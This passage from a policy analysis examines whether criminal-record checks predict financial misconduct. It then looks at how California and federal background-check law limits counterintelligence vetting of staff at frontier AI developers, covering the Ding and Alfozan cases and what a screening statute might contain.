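The advisers in the study had already passed whatever checks existed. Firms and regulators had presumably rejected the applicants who looked most dangerous, so nobody can observe how those people would have behaved as advisers. The 32 percent figure may therefore understate the risk of admitting everyone. It may also overstate that risk if customers who learn of an adviser's record are quicker to complain.

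Past misconduct on the job appears to be a much stronger warning of future misconduct than a criminal record. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7 percent had a misconduct record, that about a third of those were repeat offenders, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

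Even allegations deleted from brokers' records help predict misconduct. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2020) identified 6,660 requests to remove allegations from brokers' public records between 2007 and 2016. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. A search of the FBI's criminal files would reveal little of this history, because a customer dispute or a dismissal is not a crime.

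Section 19 does not cover violent crimes, while securities law covers every felony. Criminologists cited by Law and Mills have found that offenders tend not to specialize, which favours a mandate that covers every felony. Law and Mills give the example of Felix Sater, who was convicted in March 1993 of assaulting another broker and pleaded guilty in December 1998 to racketeering over a share scheme that cost investors at least $40 million. The securities industry's felony rule already existed in 1993, but it does not seem to have stopped him, and he was not permanently barred from the industry until February 2000.

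### Prior arrests among people who harmed their employers

Other researchers have started with known offenders and looked back at their histories. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), produced for the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen were frauds, and the others were thefts of intellectual property or sabotage. Seven of the 26 people responsible (27 percent) had prior arrests. The researchers concluded that employers should check criminal histories.

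Their figure only weakly supports that advice, because they had no comparison group of honest employees. Nearly one in three American adults has an arrest or conviction record, according to *Fair Chance Hiring in Financial Services*, a National Employment Law Project guide by Avery, Lu and colleagues. The offenders' rate, seven in 26, is slightly lower. Bank employees probably have fewer arrests than adults in general, so the offenders may still have differed from their colleagues, but the study cannot show this. The study also counted arrests, not convictions, so possibly none of the seven had a disqualifying record.

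Studies of convicted white-collar offenders have found higher shares with prior records, from 39 to 78 percent in those that Law and Mills cite. In one of these, which covered 1,090 offenders in seven federal court districts in the late 1970s, 43 percent had a prior arrest. Among those who had held executive positions or owned significant assets, 28 percent had a prior arrest and only 10 percent had a prior felony conviction. If offenders among senior staff at financial firms resemble this group, a check for felony convictions would miss about nine in ten of them.

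A check at hiring may also come too early. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 67 insider frauds, mostly in banking and finance. Where the dates were known, the frauds on average began more than five years after hiring and took almost 32 months more to detect. Nearly all the cases had led to a conviction, so they may not be typical of frauds that employers handle internally.

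In one of these cases, a bank branch manager's father had met a man in prison who later ran an identity-theft scheme. The man offered the manager $1,000 for each customer account he disclosed, and the father persuaded his son to accept. Over three months, the man asked for the details of 25 customers, and his associates withdrew $228,000. A fingerprint check on the manager could not have revealed his father's connection to the man.

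Co-workers may be better placed to notice such schemes than an employer relying on a record search. In 85 percent of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, someone else knew at least part of what the offender was planning or doing. Often that person was an accomplice or stood to benefit, but in 22 percent of incidents a co-worker knew. Among the later cases, audits were the most common means of detection, accounting for 41 percent.

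### How the risk falls with time

The longer a person goes without a new arrest, the less likely they are to offend again. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, argue that employers should stop treating a criminal record as relevant once it is old enough. They place that point where the person is no more likely to commit a crime than other people of the same age, as the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2011) explains.

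This supports Congress's decision in 2022 to let the Section 19 bar expire for most offences, though it does not show that seven years is the right period for all of them. Jeff Sedgwick, a former director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, criticized the research behind this conclusion in a 2010 paper. The CDIA, a data-industry trade association, cites his critique, but it has an interest in employers continuing to buy old records.

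Law and Mills regard a criminal record as a meaningful warning even many years later. This does not necessarily contradict Blumstein and Nakamura, because the two pairs of researchers measured different things. Blumstein and Nakamura compared people's risk of new crimes with that of the general population, which includes others with records. Law and Mills compared customer complaints among financial advisers, who are probably more law-abiding than the general population. A person could therefore be no riskier than the average adult but still riskier than the average adviser.

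A bank choosing between two applicants can reasonably compare them, but a law that bars someone no more dangerous than the average adult is harder to justify, because it applies even when no better applicant wants the job.

### How many offenders a bar catches

Suppose that, without a mandate, financial firms would hire 100,000 people, of whom 500 would later commit fraud or theft and 5,000 have a disqualifying record. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the result of screening depends on how strongly records are linked to misconduct.

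If 100 of the 500 future offenders have a record, a person with a record is nearly five times as likely to offend as a person without one. If a record raises the risk by only 32 percent, as Law found for complaints, about 32 of the 500 have one. The table shows what happens if the law bars everyone with a record.

| Result of the bar | Record makes offending nearly five times as likely | Record makes offending 32 percent more likely |
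|---|---|---|
| Future offenders excluded | 100 | About 32 |
| Future offenders still hired | 400 | About 468 |
| Harmless people excluded | 4,900 | About 4,968 |
| Net reduction in offenders after firms fill the vacancies | About 79 | About 8 |

The last row accounts for the 5,000 jobs that the firms still have to fill. If they hire people without records, 20 to 25 of the replacements will also offend.

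Even with the stronger link, the bar misses 80 percent of offenders. For each offender it excludes, it also turns away about 62 people who would have done no harm. With the weaker link, that number rises to more than 600.

Whether the bar is worthwhile depends partly on how much damage an offender does. In the cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, frauds by employees below management level caused a median loss of about $112,000. At 62 exclusions for each fraud prevented, the bar would save about $1,800 per harmless person excluded. Losing a steady job at a bank could easily cost that person more. The result would be different for very large losses, such as the $600 million that one currency trader in the 2004 study cost his bank, if criminal records help to predict them. This calculation does not address whether criminal records help to predict espionage.

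A narrower bar can exclude fewer harmless people for each person it stops from committing misconduct. If old and minor offences add little to the risk, removing them from the list of disqualifying offences, as Congress did in 2022, lets in many harmless people and few people who would commit misconduct.

Some of the people excluded would have been good employees. Avery and colleagues cite studies in which workers with records stayed in their jobs longer than others and earned promotions faster. They also describe a man with a record whom JPMorgan Chase hired in April 2020 and promoted twice in less than a year. They wrote their guide to persuade employers to hire people with records, and JPMorgan Chase's foundation funded it, so its examples are probably favourable. Workers hired despite a record may also be more capable than the average person with one.

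Screening also takes time when the person has no record. The SEC's *Rule 17f-2(a)* (2024), a statement on the paperwork that the fingerprint rule requires, estimates that securities firms prepare about 289,780 fingerprint cards a year. At half an hour per card, it puts the cost of staff time at $44.9 million, or about $155 per card, not including the FBI's fees.

### What a mandate adds

A legal mandate to screen employees can prevent misconduct only by adding to the screening employers would do anyway. More than 80 percent of American employers ran criminal background checks on applicants, according to a survey cited in the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009). Many banks and brokerages would presumably run these checks without a legal requirement, although they might lose access to FBI records.

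However, employers do not always act on what they find. Egan and colleagues found that about half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hire some of them. This is a good argument for a bar, because more information will not keep people with bad records out of the industry if some firms will knowingly hire them.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) identified thousands of advisers with histories of misconduct and found that some left federal oversight but kept advising customers under state insurance licences. Nearly 11 percent of former FINRA members who still worked in financial services had a history of misconduct, according to *Investors beware*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

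In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) examined what happened when FINRA proposed rules in 2018 and 2019 to push high-risk brokers out. About 4,062 brokers, 0.6 percent of the total, counted as high-risk in 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Where do bad brokers work and live?* (2025). They had at least one final criminal matter or at least two other specified events on their records. Many gave up their FINRA registration, but most stayed in finance with state insurance licences, where they faced less monitoring. The researchers call this leakage.

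Leakage of misconduct to other employers matters less if a mandate is meant to protect a particular institution. A thief who works in a shop instead of a bank may steal from the shop but doesn't threaten the deposit insurance fund. If the aim is to reduce misconduct overall, a study that counts only offences at the protected firms will exaggerate the benefit.

### Deterrence

Defenders of the mandates can reply that hiring data miss much of the benefit, because many people with records never apply. The SEC lists deterring them as one purpose of fingerprinting. Someone with a fraud conviction who knows that brokerages take fingerprints may look for work elsewhere, and a researcher who counted only rejections would miss this effect. In the example above, if 80 of the 100 future offenders with records never applied, the researcher would credit the bar with stopping only 20.

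J.P. Morgan and Citigroup failed to screen roughly 19,000 people properly, but only seven of them were found to be disqualified. This is consistent with the mandate deterring disqualified people from applying. However, the firms had still checked many of the 19,000 for banking offences, and their ordinary recruitment probably favoured people without convictions, so the low number does not show how many people the mandate deterred.

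A mandate might also discourage current employees from offending, since a conviction could end their careers in finance. One insider who broke into his former employer's computer system told Randazzo and colleagues that he could no longer pass a background check. He believed he would not have broken in if he had considered the consequences. However, 65 percent of the insiders in the study had not considered the consequences, so a penalty could not have deterred them.

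Avery and colleagues also warn that many people with records may not apply to financial firms because they assume the firms will not consider them. A woman whom JPMorgan Chase later hired recalled thinking that her conviction left her "doomed". The hiring data also exclude people who are deterred from applying.

If screening deters harmless people with records from applying at the same rate as future offenders, it keeps out more of both in the same proportion, and the ratio in the example stays at about 62 harmless people for each offender. The ratio improves only if future offenders are easier to deter. They might be, since a thief can look for money elsewhere. But honest applicants may give up when they read that a job requires a background check, while dishonest ones may hide their convictions and hope the firm misses them.

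### How to test the effect

The Fair Hiring in Banking Act relaxed the bar at banks while the felony rule at securities firms stayed the same, so researchers could use the change to measure both deterrence and prevention. If the old bar deterred people with criminal records from applying, more of them should now be applying to banks. If it prevented theft, theft by bank staff should have risen compared with theft at brokerages. The FDIC's 2024 report to Congress has no figures on misconduct, but researchers could use insurers' claims for theft by staff or banks' suspicious activity reports. They would also have to find out how many people knew about the change and whether banks had started hiring the people it made eligible.

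The seven-year limit allows a closer comparison. People whose offences are just under seven years old are probably much like those whose offences are just over, but only the second group can take a bank job without the FDIC's consent. Researchers could follow both groups and record their wages and any later offences, in any industry. This would show whether the bar prevented crimes or moved them elsewhere, and whether and how much it reduced people's wages.

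The fingerprinting lapses could help separate the effect of detecting people with criminal records from the effect of deterring them from applying. Applicants to a firm that failed to fingerprint its clerks may still have expected a check, so the mandate could have deterred some of them even though the firm detected no one. If the clerks the firm missed behaved no worse than those it checked, the check itself probably did little to prevent misconduct. The comparison would not show how many people the mandate had deterred.

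Where local law allows, employers could test whether vague notices about background checks deter suitable applicants by randomly varying their job advertisements. Some would only mention a check, while others would also explain which convictions disqualify an applicant and for how long. With applicants' permission, researchers could compare the criminal records of those who responded to each version and track misconduct among those hired. If the fuller explanation brought in more people with old convictions but no more misconduct, that would suggest the vaguer wording deters people who could be hired without increasing misconduct.

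## What frontier AI developers may check under current law

A frontier AI developer in California is not legally required to screen its employees, so it hires under much the same rules as other private employers. It cannot get FBI records, it must make a conditional offer before asking about convictions, and it must tell applicants about any background report it buys. These rules still allow a good deal of counterintelligence vetting, provided the developer does it itself.

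### Before the offer

Under California's Fair Chance Act, a San Francisco developer hiring an engineer who would be able to copy model weights may not ask about the applicant's convictions until it has made a conditional offer. The Act exempts jobs that legally require a criminal background check, but no law requires one for this job. The developer also cannot avoid the rule by searching the records itself. CalChamber's *Obtaining a Background Check and Investigation by Employers*, a guide from the state's chamber of commerce, warns that an early request for public records, even driving records, must not also seek conviction history.

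The developer can still ask the engineer about most things a counterintelligence officer would want to know. The Fair Chance Act concerns criminal history, and background-report laws do not govern what an applicant tells an employer directly. The developer may therefore ask whether he owns a business abroad, holds a second job or receives money from a foreign government. A spy would presumably lie, but a false answer on a signed form could later justify dismissing him without proof of theft. The developer should ask every applicant for the job the same questions. If it asked only applicants born in China, those it rejected could claim national-origin discrimination.

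Federal export law also gives the developer a reason to ask about nationality. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Companies handle this risk with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled material. The Commerce Department's guidance lists personnel screening as one element of a plan. Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The department's guidance does not appear to require a criminal-record check, so it probably does not exempt a developer from the Fair Chance Act.

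A developer that works for the government may also have to follow the 2019 federal fair-chance law, which likewise delays questions about criminal history until a conditional offer. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Fair Chance to Compete Act*, the law exempts jobs that require access to classified information or involve sensitive national security duties, as well as some law-enforcement and military posts.

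For a company in California, the federal ban on asking early about convictions adds little to a state rule it already follows. The exceptions to the federal ban do not lift the state rule, so the developer could ask an engineer early about convictions only if the job also met California's own exemption. Most people who train commercial models do no classified work, so the federal exceptions would not apply to them.

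### Buying a background report

After making the offer, the developer can pay an outside firm to look into the engineer's past. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) then applies. The Act covers many kinds of background reports besides credit reports, but only when the employer gets them from a consumer reporting agency, a firm that compiles information about people for others. According to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law, the employer must notify the applicant, give him certain rights of access, and let him correct errors in the report. The notice must be a separate document, though the company can hand it over with other hiring papers.

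California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds duties for reports on a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living "obtained through any means" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1786.2*). The act would almost certainly cover an assessment of someone's foreign ties, but it would not cover a report limited to credit information from lenders.

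The Act requires the company to give the engineer notice, get his consent and offer him a copy of the report, according to its text on the legal website FindLaw. The notice must be a document that contains only the required disclosure, including the name of the background-check firm, the purpose of the report and a summary of the engineer's right to see the firm's file on him. The company must also give him a form with a box to tick if he wants a copy. If he ticks it, the company must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report.

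The engineer can learn what the report contains even if he leaves the box blank. CalChamber's *obtaining investigative consumer reports* notes that he may inspect the background-check firm's file during business hours and get a copy there.

These duties also apply when an employer buys a report to decide whether to promote, reassign or keep someone. The Act requires authorization for "the report", so it is unclear whether one signature covers repeated checks over several years. This uncertainty affects the most sensitive AI jobs, for which Just Security recommends continuous vetting.

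Under the version of ICRAA on the legal database Counsel Stack, the background firm also may not report most convictions once seven years have passed since the person's release, parole or the end of the case. It may report an arrest without a conviction only while the case is pending, and it must have verified any court record it reports within the previous 30 days.

Two of the limits could affect a search for spies more than the limit on convictions does. First, the firm may not report "any other adverse information" more than seven years old. If the engineer took money from a foreign recruitment programme nine years ago and then stopped, the firm would probably have to leave that out. Second, the Act restricts the reporting of damaging information from interviews. If a former colleague says that the engineer secretly works for a foreign company, the firm must follow reasonable procedures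 to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge, unless the colleague is the best possible source. This protects people from malicious rumours, but a true report of espionage may be hard to confirm because there are often few witnesses.

The age limits and the ban on reporting certain other records do not apply when a government regulator explicitly requires an employer to check for those records. A brokerage has a good claim to this exception, since it must exclude people for felonies up to ten years old. An AI developer has no such regulator. Even under the exception, the rule on interviews still applies, as do the duties to notify applicants, get their consent and give them copies, so a brokerage that buys a report must still share it with an applicant who asks.

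California restricts employers' use of credit reports, which might reveal debts that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. An employer must tell the applicant which ground in the state's Labor Code allows it to use the report, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1785.20.5*. One ground is that the job involves regular access to at least $10,000 in cash. Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) shows that the Labor Code exempts businesses that a regulator oversees for compliance with federal financial-privacy law. Many financial firms therefore don't need one of these grounds, but a developer must find one that fits each job.

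Under ICRAA, as published in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), a person who wins an individual lawsuit recovers actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful or grossly negligent, which would probably describe a company that withheld reports as a matter of policy. The company cannot avoid liability by having applicants waive their rights, because the Act makes such waivers void.

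### Justifying a rejection

If the report shows a recent fraud conviction, the developer must complete the Fair Chance Act's assessment, notice and waiting period before withdrawing the offer. It must also follow the FCRA's and ICRAA's rules on rejecting someone because of a report.

A rejection over foreign ties involves fewer formal steps. The Fair Chance Act does not apply because the engineer has no conviction, and the background-report laws do not apply if he disclosed the ties in an interview. The developer's main legal risk is a discrimination claim, which it can reduce by judging conduct instead of origin. The federal rules on exporting military technology take this approach and do not treat nationality alone as a reason to deny access. A developer could more easily defend rejecting the engineer for concealing a paid post at a foreign state laboratory than for having parents in Shanghai.

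### Does the right to a copy defeat counterintelligence vetting?

Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer, complains in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from assessing employees' foreign ties. His concern is reasonable, because a report could reveal which contacts investigators know about and who told them. Even a favourable report would be useful to a foreign service, because it would show that the candidate's cover story had worked.

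However, ICRAA does not prohibit any of these assessments, and the right to a copy applies mainly to reports from outside firms. Another section of the Act, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets employers carry out their own reference checks, background investigations and employee investigations without following most of its rules. The main exception is that if the company's own staff find a public record of an arrest, indictment, conviction, civil case, tax lien or unpaid judgment, they must give the person a copy within seven days, according to FindLaw. The person can waive this right, but the company must still provide a copy if it rejects them because of the record.

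The table applies these rules to the checks a developer might want to make.

| Check | Does ICRAA apply? | Can the company keep the result from the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff interview the applicant, call references and read the applicant's publications | No | Yes |
| Company staff search a foreign business register | Apparently not | Yes |
| Company staff search court records | In part | Only if the person waives the right to a copy and the record does not lead to a rejection |
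| An outside firm reports on an applicant | Yes | No, if the applicant wants a copy |
| An outside firm investigates an employee suspected of wrongdoing | In part | At first; some duties still apply if the company acts against the employee |
| A government agency gives free advice | Probably not | Yes |

The row on suspected employees reflects an exception in ICRAA that lets an employer who suspects someone of wrongdoing buy a report on that person without telling them or getting their consent. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), some rules on adverse decisions still apply. The exception does not cover routine vetting, because having relatives or business partners abroad is not wrongdoing.

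Lyons's complaint is therefore too broad. It is more convincing for a start-up that has no security department and would have to buy the whole service than for a large developer, which can hire its own investigators. Even a large developer might need outside help with foreign languages or commercial databases, and a vendor that compiles information on individuals for a fee could fall under ICRAA.

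A company would be taking a risk if it had its lawyers commission a report to keep it secret. ICRAA does not change the protection for confidential legal communications, but a routine hiring check does not become legal advice just because a lawyer ordered it.

Overriding ICRAA alone would still leave applicants with access rights and a chance to correct errors under the FCRA when an employer buys a report. Lyons's proposal to displace state law did not mention the FCRA.

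ICRAA protects applicants least when developers do their own vetting, which is also the kind of vetting developers are most free to do. In particular, applicants lose a safeguard against mistaken identity. If a purchased report confuses two researchers whose Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet, the applicant can find and correct the mistake, but if the company's own staff confuse them, the applicant may never learn why they lost the offer.

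### The conviction of Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Lyons reports that Ding was found guilty on 14 counts and had stolen more than 2,000 pages, including designs for Google's sixth-generation AI chip. According to Lyons, he promoted the designs to investors in China as his company's advantage over competitors.

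Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Ding was secretly building his business in China while stealing from Google. Feith wanted companies to watch more closely for undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity.

A criminal-record check would probably not have flagged Ding. Neither Lyons nor Feith mentions an earlier conviction, though neither says he had none. A closer look at his foreign ties when Google hired him might not have flagged him either, if he had not yet started the business. Google would have had a better chance of finding it by regularly asking employees about outside work and checking foreign business registers. Its own staff could have done both, and ICRAA would not have required Google to give Ding a copy of the results.

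### The charges against an OpenAI engineer

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tried the allegations.

On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the complaint, as summarized in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, security cameras showed Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. On 5 October the cameras allegedly showed him checking behind the television, and staff found a similar recorder in his bag later that day. OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly taken model weights,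 source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting private conversations, not with espionage. On 19 October magistrate judge Alex Tse refused to release him because he might flee. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A court filing described by The Indian Express alleges that this person tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to look up executives' visits to the country.

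In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But in a later filing, on 23 November, they said they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer, many of which might contain trade secrets. They also said he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. His lawyer denied that he had any "special or covert ties" to that government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

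The next day, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reported that his trial was due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers planned to ask for a delay. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

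None of these reports mentions a previous conviction, so a criminal-record check probably would not have flagged Alfozan either. It is less clear whether counterintelligence vetting would have. If his contacts in Saudi Arabia predated July 2025, OpenAI could have asked about them. But many people have powerful acquaintances in their home countries, and prosecutors with access to his devices had still not charged him with working for any of them.

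Vetting based on immigration status or access to model weights might also have missed him. Alfozan has a green card, and export-control rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a review limited to foreign persons under those rules would not have included him. The recorder was in a meeting room, where it could capture business plans and research discussions without access to the weights. If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught him through physical security and its own investigation, which needed no new legal powers.

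The case also raised questions about how many employees would need close vetting. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage, and that the shared code does not include model weights. A company that shares its research widely internally must either vet much of its workforce closely or accept that many people who have had only a basic check can see valuable information.

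### What Congress and the White House have asked for

On 29 April 2026, three months after Ding's conviction, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote about Chinese espionage to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators asked how each company vetted and monitored people with privileged access, how many people could reach model weights, and how many of them were Chinese nationals. They asked for written answers by 26 May. The questions appear in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

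In one question, the senators asked which jobs, if any, were too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold. Naming such jobs might satisfy the senators but give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim, while naming none might make a company appear careless about espionage. The letters did not require companies to screen anyone, nor did they protect companies that did so from state employment law.

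The White House offered practical help with vetting in its June 2026 memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). But after a House hearing that July, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted that AI still had no dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one the White House had ordered for quantum technology.

Government help could nevertheless avoid much of the difficulty with ICRAA. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. ICRAA covers reporting agencies that compile reports "for monetary fees or dues", so a government agency that charged nothing would probably not count as one. The agency could also use intelligence that private investigators cannot obtain.

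Suppose an agency advises an AI developer to keep an engineer away from model weights but does not explain why. The engineer would find it hard to challenge the recommendation. If the developer withdraws its job offer and he sues for discrimination, it may have to justify a decision whose reasons it does not know. NSPM-11 offers companies help with vetting, but a presidential memorandum cannot repeal employment laws, so companies would still have to defend their decisions under those laws.

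## What a screening statute for AI developers would need

Congress could adapt most parts of the financial mandates for AI developers, including the fingerprint check, the list of disqualifying crimes, the application for consent and the fines. Neither mandate contains a test for foreign influence, so Congress would have to write that part itself or borrow it from the rules for nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens.

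No proposal published by early December 2026 appears to build on Section 19 or the securities fingerprinting rule. This section therefore considers how an AI statute could be drafted with those laws as a model, though several current proposals would supply parts of it.

### Proposals in circulation

Lyons asks for the broadest powers. He would require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks of every federal contractor and grant recipient. He would also give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check their employees without following California's ICRAA. His testimony does not specify what would disqualify an employee, who would decide, or how the employee could appeal.

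The narrower override that Just Security suggests, limited to procedural rules for sensitive AI roles, would still require Congress to define those roles.

The main House proposals on frontier AI would do neither. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, on 4 June. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but would preserve state laws of general applicability. ICRAA and California's Fair Chance Act apply to employers in every industry, so both would survive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, likewise reports that the draft leaves general privacy, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in place.

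The draft's transparency section would require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect model weights from unauthorized transfer. Other sections would provide for outside audits and protect whistleblowers. None of these sections would require developers to vet their staff. Later parts of the draft deal with research security and a report on the security of model weights.

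In July the two representatives introduced the draft's safety provisions separately in a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would displace state rules for AI developers on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It too preserves generally applicable laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no duty to vet employees. A developer would have to report an engineer who copied model weights without permission, but the bill does not appear to require the developer to vet the engineer beforehand.

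The FRONTIER Act might still lead to vetting indirectly. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks and could try to include background checks among the measures that protect weights. If the resulting regulation required criminal checks for certain jobs, California's Fair Chance Act would stop applying to those jobs. But the regulation could not give developers access to the FBI's files or override ICRAA.

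LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

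A Senate bill, S. 5601, comes closer to personnel vetting. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September, and it is before the Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies that have or want Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would report their policies on personnel vetting and insider threats with each bid, and recertify them at least every 90 days. The Pentagon would learn how its suppliers vet their staff, but the reporting duty would not give companies access to FBI records or protect them from state law.

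### The financial mandates, part by part

The table shows what each part of the financial mandates might become.

| Part | In banking and securities | In a statute for AI developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | Insured banks; registered securities firms | Companies that train models above a set amount of computing power, and companies that store the weights | AI developers have no licence that marks them out |
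| Covered jobs | Everyone on a bank's payroll; most securities staff | Anyone who can copy weights, grant access to them or disable safeguards, including contractors | Other secrets are valuable too |
| Disqualifying facts | Listed crimes; in securities, also injunctions and industry bars | Recent convictions for espionage, trade-secret theft, computer fraud or export violations; hidden payments from named foreign bodies | Most foreign ties are lawful |
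| FBI records | Existing laws open the files | A new law opens them, and an agency reads the results | The files reveal little about life abroad |
| Employer's duty | Reasonable inquiry at banks; fingerprints at securities firms | No access until the agency clears the person, and repeat checks afterwards | Delay |
| Consent and appeal | FDIC for banks; FINRA and the SEC for securities firms | An agency decides, and the person can appeal to a court | Some evidence may be classified |
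| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day and prison under Section 19 | Fines for giving access to people without clearance | Heavy fines encourage needless rejections |
| State law | Exemptions, and preemption where laws conflict | A clause that lists the displaced rules | Applicants lose protections |

### Companies and jobs

A screening statute could define the companies it covers as the FRONTIER Act does. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months.

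The lower tier suits a vetting law better, because a company that has trained a powerful model has weights to steal even if it sells nothing. The definition also leaves out cloud companies that store weights for others, and a vetting law would need to add them.

Within a company, coverage should depend on what a person can access, as it does under the SEC's fingerprinting rule. Covering people because they are on the payroll, as Section 19 does, makes little sense if the danger is that someone will copy the model weights. A developer could then exempt most of its employees, as brokerages can, by documenting how its systems keep them away from the weights.

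Requiring screening for everyone who can reach the model weights would reward good security. If 2,000 people at a company can reach the weights, the company could vet all of them or cut the number to 50 and vet those. Cutting the number is cheaper and leaves fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

A developer can also enforce the rule more reliably than the brokerages that failed to screen their clerks, because it uses software to control access to model weights. That software could withhold credentials from anyone the agency has not cleared.

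A statute that covered only employees with access to model weights would have missed Ding, who stole chip designs, and probably Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of recording meetings. Extending it to every job that involves valuable secrets would cover more such people, but at companies that share code widely it would also cover most of the research staff. A legal mandate is also harder to justify for secrets such as business plans, because their theft mainly harms the company, which already has reason to protect them.

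### Facts that should disqualify

A statute for AI developers could list espionage, theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, export violations and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, each with a time limit. Neither financial list fits AI developers, since securities law covers drunk driving and Section 19 might miss export violations.

Such a list would catch very few people. Lyons puts federal economic-espionage prosecutions at ten to twenty a year. Even if all of them ended in conviction, there would be 100 to 200 convictions in ten years, and few of those people would ever apply to an AI developer. Computer-fraud convictions would add some. The conviction check is cheap and worth having, but it would do little against espionage.

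Foreign influence is much harder to write into a list than a criminal conviction. A court convicts in public, after the accused has had a chance to contest the charge. Anyone can look up the conviction, and the person can show that the record is wrong or that the time limit has passed. An officer judging foreign influence is making a prediction based on an engineer's family, money, travel and contacts, perhaps with intelligence that the engineer may not see, and another officer could weigh the same facts differently.

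Another of Lyons's proposals would turn some foreign ties into facts an employer can check. On the recommendation of the director of national intelligence, the president or another executive official would designate particular talent-recruitment programmes, front businesses and other bodies as "Foreign Economic Espionage Organizations". Knowingly taking money or other benefits from one would be a crime. Lyons compares this to the law against supporting designated terrorist groups, and argues that it would give companies grounds to dismiss employees who belong to such programmes.

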